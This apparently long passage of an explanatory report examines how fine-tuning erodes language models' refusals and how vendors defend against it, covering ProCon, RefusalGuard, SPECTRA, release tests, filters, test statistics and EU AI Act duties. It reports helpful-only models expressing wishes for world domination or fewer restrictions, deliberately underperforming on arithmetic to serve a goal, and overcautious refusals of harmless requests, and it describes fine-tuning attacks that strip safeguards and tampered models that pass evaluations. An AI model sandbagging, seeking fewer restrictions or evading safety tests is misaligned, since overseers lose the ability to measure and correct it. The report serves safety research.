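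The average share of prompts that got a reply without a refusal phrase rose from 6% before fine-tuning to 61% afterwards. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the training file lowered it to 35%, and the model did just as well on the reasoning test.

The safety examples worked better on the plain requests than they did on average. A judge model scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score on these two sets from about 1.0 to 1.9, and the safety examples brought it back to 1.1. This remedy for accidental damage therefore requires little of the customer, who trains on about 6% more examples and runs some risk of an overcautious model.

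Whether any vendor quietly adds such examples to customers' files is guesswork.

### Is a weak update a safeguard?

Gemini 1.5 kept its refusals in FineTuneBench and learned almost nothing, which suggests that a vendor could crudely protect refusals by making fine-tuning too weak to damage them. The vendor could use fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or a smaller adapter.

Vendors may choose fine-tuning settings for reasons other than safety. Google's *Tuning API* says the default number of epochs comes from benchmarking to "optimize model output quality". Amazon caps jobs for its Nova models at five epochs, which limits how strongly customers can train, but attributing either choice to safety would be speculation. Small adapters also save vendors money.

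Weak updates preserve refusals up to a point. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples left refusals intact, but training on 5,000 weakened them badly. A customer with a large training file would therefore weaken refusals without intending to.

The strength of the update also matters less than what the customer trains on. Cao and colleagues used the same adapter size and number of steps in all their LoRA runs, but refusals weakened in most of the models trained on instruction data and in very few of those trained on maths or medical questions. If a vendor limited update strength for every customer, models trained on maths or medical data would usually learn less, with no gain in safety.

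Stopping training early is not a reliable safeguard either, because refusals weaken quickly at the start. In the runs where refusals weakened, about 40% of the weakening happened in the first eighth of training. Du and colleagues also found that the refusal direction moved most sharply at the start, with a large shift after a single epoch. Early stopping would work only if the model learned the customer's task faster than it lost its refusals, which may happen with easy tasks.

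A weak mechanism is thus a poor safeguard, because it preserves refusals most reliably when the training is too weak to teach the model the customer's content, which is what the customer paid for.

### Restricting the direction of the update

A more precise approach lets training change the model a lot, except in the parts of its internal states that drive refusals. Du and colleagues' method, ProCon, does this using the refusal direction $r$, which they compute by subtracting one average state from another, as Arditi and colleagues did.

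Before training, they run the original model on the customer's examples and record how far each internal state $x$ extends along that direction:

$$z_0 = r^{\top}x$$

During training they measure the same quantity again, now called $z_t$, and add a penalty for any change:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum |z_t - z_0|$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers all layers and all tokens of the reply, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a state had a value of 3.0 along the refusal direction and training moved it to 1.8, its penalty would be 1.2 times $\alpha$. Moving the state in any other direction adds no penalty.

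A penalty with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 helped protect refusals without hurting task performance. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 or 2 throughout training protected refusals better but made the model learn less. Since the refusal direction moves most at the start of training, the researchers applied the strong penalty only in the early epochs, then removed it. They also added the 1,000 safety examples, because a customer's harmless data has no harmful requests to contrast with the harmless ones.

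The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat, all with the same customer data:

| Method | Harmful prompts answered without a refusal phrase | Score on the reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 6.1% | 41.6% |
| ordinary LoRA | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| LoRA with safety examples | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| freezing the layers most important for safety | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| projecting the finished update onto a "safety subspace" | 42.6% | 57.2% |
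| ProCon, strong early penalty | 20.5% | 66.4% |
| ProCon, strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% |

Freezing layers and projecting the update are blunter restrictions, and both reduced the gain in reasoning from training. Ordinary training improved the reasoning score by 24.4 points. Freezing layers lost about a quarter of that gain and projection lost more than a third, while ProCon preserved all of it. With either freezing or projection, the model still answered over 40% of the harmful prompts.

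The full method also worked on two other models. It reduced the share of harmful prompts answered without a refusal from 71% to 9% in Llama 3 8B and from 69% to 18% in Qwen2 7B, with reasoning scores within a point of ordinary training. Much of the reduction depends on the safety examples, though, since with the early penalty alone the share in Llama 3 was still 38%.

ProCon makes training longer, and the best number of early epochs differs from model to model. It also needs access to internal states, so only the vendor could apply it to a closed model.

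### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, took the idea further in May 2026. They protect several refusal directions per layer instead of one, and they leave the model's weights alone. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a small set of directions in the original model that drive refusals. These directions span a "refusal subspace" at each chosen layer.
2. Freeze the model and attach small trainable modules that edit its internal states as it runs. Like a LoRA adapter, each module has a low rank.
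3. Train the modules on the customer's examples, and measure how much of each edit falls inside the refusal subspace.
4. Add that amount to the loss as a penalty.

If $h$ is the internal state before the edit, $\tilde{h}$ the state after it, and $P$ the matrix that keeps only the part inside the refusal subspace, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde{h} - h)\rVert^2$$

averaged over the edited positions and summed over layers. Suppose that a state had three numbers and the refusal subspace was the first of them. An edit of (2, 5, −1) would have a penalty of $2^2 = 4$ times $\lambda$, while an edit of (0, 5, −1) would have none.

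After Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on medical exam questions with ordinary LoRA, its harmful compliance rate was 33% to 38% on three sets of test prompts. With RefusalGuard, the rate was 4% to 5%, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% with LoRA. Training on maths problems and general instructions gave similar results, with RefusalGuard lowering accuracy by 1.7 and 2.3 points respectively. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it lowered maths accuracy by 3.7 points.

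A further experiment on the Llama model varied the strength of the penalty:

| $\lambda$ | Harmful compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74.9% |

The original model complied with 7% of harmful requests. The first 29 points of improvement in refusals lowered the task score by less than one point, and the last 5 lowered it by 2.3. Most of the damage to refusals was apparently unnecessary for learning the task.

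These gains may be overstated, because Asif and Amiri's ordinary training seems to have been unusually damaging. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions with LoRA, and their model complied with at most about 1% of harmful requests. Asif and Amiri used more adversarial test prompts, which may explain part of the difference. A vendor whose training gives results like Cao and colleagues' would have little to gain from RefusalGuard on such data.

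The paper's own safety measures also conflict. After the medical training, the RefusalGuard model supposedly refused about 95% of harmful requests, yet 24% to 27% of its replies got the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, which a refusal shouldn't get. With ordinary LoRA the share was 39% to 43%, so by this measure RefusalGuard cut the share by less than half.

### Do these methods escape the trade-off?

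Models can mostly still learn skills such as reasoning or answering exam questions when a vendor protects their refusals. Du and colleagues found almost no loss of learning, and Asif and Amiri found a loss of a few points at most when the customer's data was harmless.

It is less clear how well the new methods would suit customers who want to teach facts that the model at first declines to give, as in FineTuneBench. Such a model has to stop refusing some questions, but the methods penalise changes along the directions that drive refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal share a core. If the protected directions belong to that core, a strong penalty could preserve the reply "There is no known person called Falekefud Rabajevu" along with the safety refusals. The customer would then have the same problem as with Gemini 1.5, but caused by a safeguard.

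SEAT, a method from Shen and colleagues, taught new facts while keeping refusals about other unknown things, because it penalised changes only on questions with invented names. A vendor could likewise penalise changes only on harmful requests, which may preserve safety refusals without penalising changes on the customer's own questions. Someone would need to test this on a dataset like the one about fictional people, measuring safety refusals and knowledge refusals separately.

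### Testing the tuned model before release

OpenAI and Microsoft say that they test tuned models and block those that fail. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm, illicit acts, hate, propaganda and sexual content involving minors. Every category has a pass threshold. If too many replies fail, the customer can't deploy the model, but can see which categories it failed and retrain it. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests.

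Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of content as in its data check. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for the training run if the model fails.

Google's documents describe something weaker than a release test. Google Cloud customers can choose to set up an automatic evaluation that runs when a tuning job finishes, a feature still in preview. Google may also run its own safety tests on tuned Gemini models, but that is a guess.

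Nobody can yet predict from a customer's file whether tuning will damage refusals, so in principle release tests are the best fit, because they measure the damage directly, whatever caused it. Their value depends on details that the two companies' guides leave out, especially the thresholds and the number of test prompts. If a tuned model complies with 5% of harmful requests in some category and the vendor tries 20 of them, the chance that the model refuses all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

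The choice of categories matters too. In the experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. None of these is among the four categories Microsoft lists, but OpenAI's "illicit" category should cover at least malware and fraud.

Fine-tuning may also make the tests less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports less consistent safety results after fine-tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that a model someone has deliberately tampered with can look harmless under evaluation. Release tests are therefore better at catching accidental damage than deliberate tampering.

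False alarms in a vendor's safety tests hurt its customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The model failed the safety tests. The developer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed before, with the same seed and settings, and the resulting model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and advised waiting a day or two. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a change on the vendor's side can hold up a customer's product.

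### Repairing the model afterwards

If a tuned model fails, the vendor could restore its refusals instead of discarding the model. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026), Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues proposed SPECTRA, a way to do this by editing the weights once, with no further training.

They first run harmful prompts through the tuned model and look at what one layer's weight matrix $W$ produces. From these outputs they find the few directions that are most active on harmful prompts. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that keeps only those directions, and let $r$ be the refusal direction of the original model, from before the customer's training. The new matrix is

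$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W$$

For an input $x$, the old output was $h = Wx$, and the new one is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

So the edit adds the refusal direction to the output in an amount that depends on the input. If $r^{\top}\Pi h$ were 4 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one, the harmful request would get 40 times as large a push towards refusal. The model needs no separate classifier to decide when to apply the edit.

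The researchers tried five public models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance, three from Llama 2 7B Chat and two from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows compliance with harmful requests from each model's own field, and the change in how often it refused 1,000 ordinary harmless instructions:

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After the repair | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
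|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 |

The benefit was large for Gemma and uneven for Llama. All three Llama models already refused all 100 general harmful requests, so they could not improve on that test. The Llama finance model did not improve on two of the tests that simulate attacks on a model's refusals.

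The models kept most of their abilities. Scores on two medical tests didn't change, and scores on the law and finance tests rose or fell by about three points at most. The Gemma finance model, which needed the most repair, lost 5 points on one general reading test and 3.5 on another language test. Other ways of adding refusals to a finished model can have much worse side effects. One older method, which adds the refusal direction to the internal states, increased refusals of harmless requests by 94 points on average.

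The figures on harmless requests may make SPECTRA look better than it is, because they come from ordinary Alpaca instructions. Bianchi and colleagues' overcautious models also answered such instructions, but they refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Those prompts are also the most likely to trigger an edit tuned to harmful requests, so a pharmacist's question about lethal doses would be a better test than a request for a recipe.

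The researchers also had to choose the strength of the edit and the number of directions separately for each model. A vendor with thousands of tuned models would have to automate these choices and still test each model afterwards.

In the Llama medical model, restoring the original model's refusal direction worked much better than strengthening the tuned model's own. The layer that Chhabra and colleagues edited wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction, almost entirely because earlier layers passed it a weaker signal rather than because its own weights had changed. This may help explain why refusals weaken, and it fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal fades on its way to the answer.

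### Filtering the answers

Fine-tuning doesn't change a vendor's filters, so they can block a harmful answer even when the model no longer refuses. Gemini's default settings include an independent layer of protection against child sexual abuse material and the recitation of copyrighted text, according to Google's *Safety overview*. Customers can add filters for hate, harassment, and sexual or dangerous content. Google warns that the default protection may not meet an organisation's needs.

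Filters can't replace refusals. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. A model that refuses can explain why and suggest something safer, while a filter may return nothing, leaving the customer's application blank. A filter also has to judge each case from the text, and it will let through harmful answers it doesn't recognise.

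A vendor could improve on this with a filter that detects harmful requests from the model's internal states, which still indicate harmfulness even when fine-tuning has removed refusals. The filter would need little extra compute because the model already computes those states, but Cao and colleagues' probe was less accurate on unfamiliar sets of requests.

### Customers with good reasons to want fewer refusals

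Some customers fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. A security team may need it to analyse malware, and a laboratory that tests models for dangerous biology knowledge can't measure much if the model declines every question.

The safeguards described so far hinder these customers. Loosening a filter doesn't help when the model itself refuses, as Wu and colleagues saw with Gemini's replies about fictional people. Microsoft says its thresholds for tuned models are not tied to a customer's custom content filter, so a customer with a looser filter still has to pass the standard release test.

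Training a model never to refuse is also a poor answer. Researchers use such "helpful-only" models for purposes such as testing for dangerous abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five of them: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two based on Qwen models.

Some of them misbehaved well beyond answering harmful requests. Jinx, a version of Qwen3 32B, suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to ordinary questions and expressed a wish for world domination. The Sonnet 4 version misbehaved in this way much less often, and when it did, it mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Most of the models also went along with users who described delusions.

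They were also hard to steer. Most of them helped with harmful requests even when the general instructions at the start of the conversation were to refuse, though they could follow other instructions. This matters for a business, which might want a model to discuss malware with its analysts but not with the public. However, the Sonnet 4.5 version still often refused, and both it and Jinx often expressed regret when the user asked about a harmful answer they had just given.

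To test whether the training itself was responsible, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. They mixed in some maths questions to preserve general abilities. Many of the same problems appeared. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, harmful compliance stayed low and they saw no severe misbehaviour.

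As a remedy, they tested training the models to have a character, not just to stop refusing. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act, and trained the models on questions and answers about it. In one version, they also trained on invented documents based on the constitution. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests, but they misbehaved less in other ways, rarely expressed regret, and were better at refusing when instructed to.

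After the remedy, the models still often validated delusions and showed less sympathy to users in distress. Those trained on the invented documents were also more likely to deliberately do badly on arithmetic when doing well would have interfered with a goal they had been given. This is a serious flaw for a laboratory that measures dangerous abilities, because its tests would underestimate a model that hides what it can do.

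The study did not test models with narrower permissions, such as one that answers questions about malware but keeps its other refusals. Such a model would be closer to what most of these customers need. For now, a vendor would probably serve them better by training and testing one itself, and controlling who can use it, than by letting each customer weaken a general model's refusals.

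## What does a surviving refusal show about the robustness of safety training?

FineTuneBench can look like good news for AI safety. Instruction tuning taught Gemini 1.5 to refuse, and fine-tuning failed to stop it. One might conclude that safety training is robust, and that a vendor can let customers train its model without worrying that it will start helping with crimes. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

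- Refusals of harmful requests last as well as replies that there is no such person.
- Other vendors' services affect refusals in the same way as Google's service did in 2024.
- Refusals would also outlast the strongest training a customer can buy.
- They would outlast data that someone has chosen to do harm.

### From unknown people to harmful requests

Training can remove one kind of refusal and leave another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal share a core but have separate triggers, and GPT-4o mini may be an example. After Wu and colleagues trained it on news questions, it declined only 4% of questions about future events. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study from the National Research Council Canada, found that GPT-4o mini complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning than before.

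The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different training data and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards in between. Still, it suggests that we can't infer the state of one kind of refusal from the other.

### Other services and stronger training

FineTuneBench contradicts the assumption that Gemini's result applies to other services, since the GPT models learned the facts about fictional people that Gemini did not. Vendors also change their services over time, so the result may no longer hold even for Google's.

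The assumption about stronger training is also wrong, since Zhao and colleagues got Gemini 1.5 to answer questions about fictional people by training it much more heavily. Safety refusals can fail in the same way, as they did in Guo and colleagues' longer LoRA runs.

### Data chosen to do harm

If refusals survive fine-tuning on ordinary data, that is only weak evidence that they would survive a deliberate attack. Ordinary customers choose training data for reasons unrelated to refusals, while an attacker can look for the data that damages refusals most. If one in 1,000 possible training files would remove a model's refusals, an ordinary customer would almost never upload one by accident, but an attacker could keep trying files until one worked, and would need far fewer attempts with some idea of what to look for.

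In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief based on their earlier experiments, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning on data chosen to do harm removed many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat. Ordinary datasets weakened the safeguards less. FAR.AI used fine-tuning to remove most of the safety refusals from Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the two Gemini models in FineTuneBench.

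### Why a failed attempt proves so little

Let $R(f)$ be a model's harmful compliance after a fine-tuning procedure $f$, which includes the data, the settings and the number of steps. Let $F$ be the set of all procedures that someone could use. Whether the model is robust depends on the most damaging procedure in that set:

$$R_{\max} = \max_{f \in F} R(f)$$

An experiment tries only a few procedures, $f_1$ to $f_k$, so it gives a lower bound:

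$$R_{\max} \ge \max\big(R(f_1), \dots, R(f_k)\big)$$

Suppose three attempts leave harmful compliance at 2%, 3% and 2%. $R_{\max}$ is then at least 3%, but it could still be 95%. If a fourth attempt raises compliance to 70%, $R_{\max}$ is at least 70%, even if every later attempt fails.

Gemini's knowledge refusals show how far a lower bound can fall below what fine-tuning can achieve. FineTuneBench's results indicated that fine-tuning could teach Gemini 1.5 at least 5% of a set of facts about fictional people. Zhao and colleagues later reached more than 90% on a smaller set.

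A surviving refusal is better evidence of robust safety training when there is independent evidence that the further fine-tuning was strong enough to change a model. Cao and colleagues' training on maths problems left refusals mostly intact in seven models but damaged them in OLMo 2 13B, which suggests that the other seven are more robust to this training. The Gemini models in FineTuneBench learned almost nothing from their fine-tuning, so there is no such evidence that it was strong enough.

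Researchers would have to try every procedure in $F$ to establish an upper bound, or prove that the bound holds for all of them. Neither is feasible when a customer can upload almost any file.

### Is it enough to be robust under the vendor's own limits?

A vendor could reply that this standard is too strict for a closed model. Only Google can train Gemini with whatever learning rate and number of steps it likes. If its fine-tuning service allows only weak training, and that training leaves the refusals in place, then it doesn't matter what stronger training would do in a laboratory.

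This reply is right about what to measure. It holds when the vendor has tested the strongest settings it sells on the kinds of data its customers upload, and repeats the tests whenever it changes the service or the model.

The Canadian result for GPT-4o mini is evidence of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned the model through OpenAI's service, as any customer would, on 14,624 examples for five epochs, or about 2,285 steps at the maximum batch size of 32. The training clearly changed the model, because the version trained on the Dolly dataset sometimes wrote threats and insults that the researchers did not see from the original. Yet the tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests on average than the original.

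But the result is evidence about OpenAI's whole service, not just the model's safety training. According to the job's log, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating one tuned model against its usage policies before enabling it. The researchers suspect that OpenAI also added safeguards during training or when the model answered, but they couldn't check. If such a safeguard preserved the refusals, the same model might lose them without it.

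The reply is weaker against deliberate attacks. A vendor can limit the settings to few enough combinations to test, but customers can still submit a practically unlimited variety of training files. A vendor that relies on weak training could also accidentally remove the protection, for example by raising its base learning rate so that customers' models learn new facts more easily.

The reply fails for models with public weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose the learning rate, update the whole model and train for as long as they can afford. The vendor can't screen the data, test the result or withdraw the model. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on just 100 everyday instructions removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. A closed model would be equally exposed if someone stole its weights, so the reply also assumes that the vendor can keep them secure.

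In January 2024, Henderson and colleagues argued that fine-tuning services had brought the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. They thought closed models might become easier to protect, though this might mean letting companies inspect all their customers' data. OpenAI and Microsoft now test tuned models before release, so the gap between closed and open models has probably widened for accidental damage to safety training. It is less clear that the gap has widened for deliberate attacks, given FAR.AI's attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro a year after Henderson and colleagues made their argument.

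### How small changes alter a safety score

Any claim about robustness also depends on how reliably testers can measure harmful compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* mainly investigates this reliability.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, separately on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five epochs, which gave 100 tuned models. Another experiment with Llama added 50. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and another language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

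Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the rise depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. If a researcher compared one run with a new safeguard to one run without it, the choice of seeds alone could produce an apparent nine-point improvement.

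The same tuned model gave different results when the researchers repeated the test. Their main setting for these repeats was a temperature of 0.7, at which the model picks each token partly at random, whereas at 0 it always picks the most likely token. One tuned Llama model, asked to write abuse about Asian students, criticised the user in one answer and wrote the abuse in another. A model therefore has some probability of refusing each request, and a single answer gives little information about that probability. Scores generally varied more between repeats for tuned models than for untuned ones.

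Llama's harmful compliance was always higher on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral's showed no clear difference.

The score also treats very different answers as equally bad. When the researchers asked for insults to use on a relative, one model made a harmless remark about the economy, which counted as compliance. Counting only refusals can hide harm as well. The tuned versions of GPT-4o mini refused more often, but some of the answers they did give were nastier.

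In the additional experiment with Llama, the researchers tested whether the training process itself causes the damage. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on Llama's answers raised harmful compliance far less than training on the original ones, and one epoch on the Dolly questions with Llama's answers lowered it. New content in the answers therefore seems to cause most of the damage, at least in this model.

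The study has a significant weakness as evidence about refusals because the researchers describe both open models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions. If they used the base versions, the models had few learned refusals to lose, and some of the rise in compliance may have come from the models getting better at following requests. This problem affects the findings about random variation less.

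### What zero out of 100 means

Suppose a tuned model complies with none of the 100 harmful requests in a test. If the requests are a random sample of the kind the tester cares about, and the model's true rate of harmful compliance is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%.

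For $n$ requests without a single harmful answer, the upper limit is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model refuses all 288 requests that Cao and colleagues used, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 1%. If it complies with one, its measured rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate can matter in a popular product. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a month, the model would give about 100 harmful answers.

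These limits apply only to the model that the tester examined. Cao and colleagues found that another training run on the same file can produce a much less safe model. If none of $k$ training runs loses its refusals, the same formula gives an upper limit on the share of runs that would lose them.

| Result of the test | What the tester wants to know | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| no harmful answers to 100 requests | harmful compliance of this model | 3% |
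| no harmful answers to 288 requests | harmful compliance of this model | 1% |
| 3 runs, all keep their refusals | share of runs that lose them | 63% |
| 5 runs, all keep their refusals | share of runs that lose them | 45% |
| 14 runs, all keep their refusals | share of runs that lose them | 19% |

Three runs in which refusals survive can't rule out that the training setup usually damages them, though this doesn't mean such damage is likely.

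Asking each model more questions does little to solve this problem. If a tester averages the results of $k$ runs with $n$ requests each, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)$$

where $p$ is now the average rate of harmful compliance across runs and $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rates between them. Suppose that $p$ is 10% and $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points. With one run and 288 requests, the typical error is 5.3 points. Asking five times as many requests reduces it only to 5.1, while using five runs with 288 requests each reduces it to 2.4.

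A customer who trains a model once and never retrains it mainly needs to test that model thoroughly. A researcher who makes a claim about a dataset or a safeguard needs results from several fine-tuning runs. Several runs also matter to a customer who retrains every month, unless someone tests each new version before release.

### A sound test

To test whether a vendor's fine-tuning service preserves refusals, researchers should first ask the untuned model every test question several times at the temperature users will get, then do the same with the tuned models. They should train at least five models with the default settings and five with the strongest settings the service offers, and repeat this with different kinds of data, including everyday instructions and exam questions.

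Each model should get four sets of questions:

| Questions | What they measure | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| questions from the training file, both word for word and reworded | whether the training worked | few right answers |
| at least 300 harmful requests from many categories | safety refusals | more harmful compliance than before tuning |
| questions about invented people who are not in the file | knowledge refusals | more made-up answers than before tuning |
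| harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous | excess refusal | more refusals than before tuning |

If a fine-tuned model correctly answers few of the questions it was trained on, as with Gemini in FineTuneBench, its surviving refusals are little evidence of robustness. Safety tests also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

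Since the untuned and tuned models get the same requests, the researchers can count the requests on which the outcome changed. Suppose that, on a single pass through 288 harmful requests, the tuned model newly complies with six and newly refuses one. If changes in both directions were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be towards compliance about 6% of the time. So a net rise of five harmful answers is a reason to test further, but not yet clear evidence of damage.

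It would also help to train some models on the original model's own answers, as the Canadian researchers did. If those models keep their refusals and the models trained on the customer's content lose them, the content is the likely cause. If both groups lose them, researchers should look at the training procedure.

### Who answers for a tuned model?

In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act. It places most duties on the "provider", which is roughly whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Gemini, and for the systems that companies build with them.

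A customer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model will rarely become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

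Customers of closed models often can't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$) for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than these thresholds. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose a vendor trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer then trains it for three epochs on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The customer's training covers 15 million tokens, a millionth of the original amount, and would have to cover 5 trillion to reach a third.

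According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and customers who exceed it generally have to document only their own changes. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not legally binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The threshold is a poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals, because fine-tuning on the 100 examples that removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals took only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. The threshold may still be a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork.

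The vendor remains the provider of the original model. If that model counts as having systemic risk, the vendor has to evaluate it and reduce those risks, which include risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A vendor that sells fine-tuning should presumably consider how it affects refusals, but the Commission's summary of these duties gives no maximum rate of compliance with harmful requests for tuned models. When fine-tuning runs on the vendor's own service, the vendor also controls the weights, which could strengthen the case for holding it responsible for the change.

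The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Customers can take on much heavier duties depending on how they use a model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. The tool ranks job applicants by their CVs, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it hasn't changed the model. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that had support or input from companies including Microsoft.

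Schnurr thinks it is uncertain whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs. Retraining an existing high-risk system can also trigger a new assessment if the change wasn't planned for in the original assessment. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such modifications. Xinhua reports that the rules for some high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

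A customer could also be liable for harm under other laws. Henderson and colleagues describe a company that tunes a model for a school app without realising that tuning has weakened its safeguards. They recommend that vendors warn customers of this risk, because a customer who relied on the original model's safety could be responsible for what the tuned model does.
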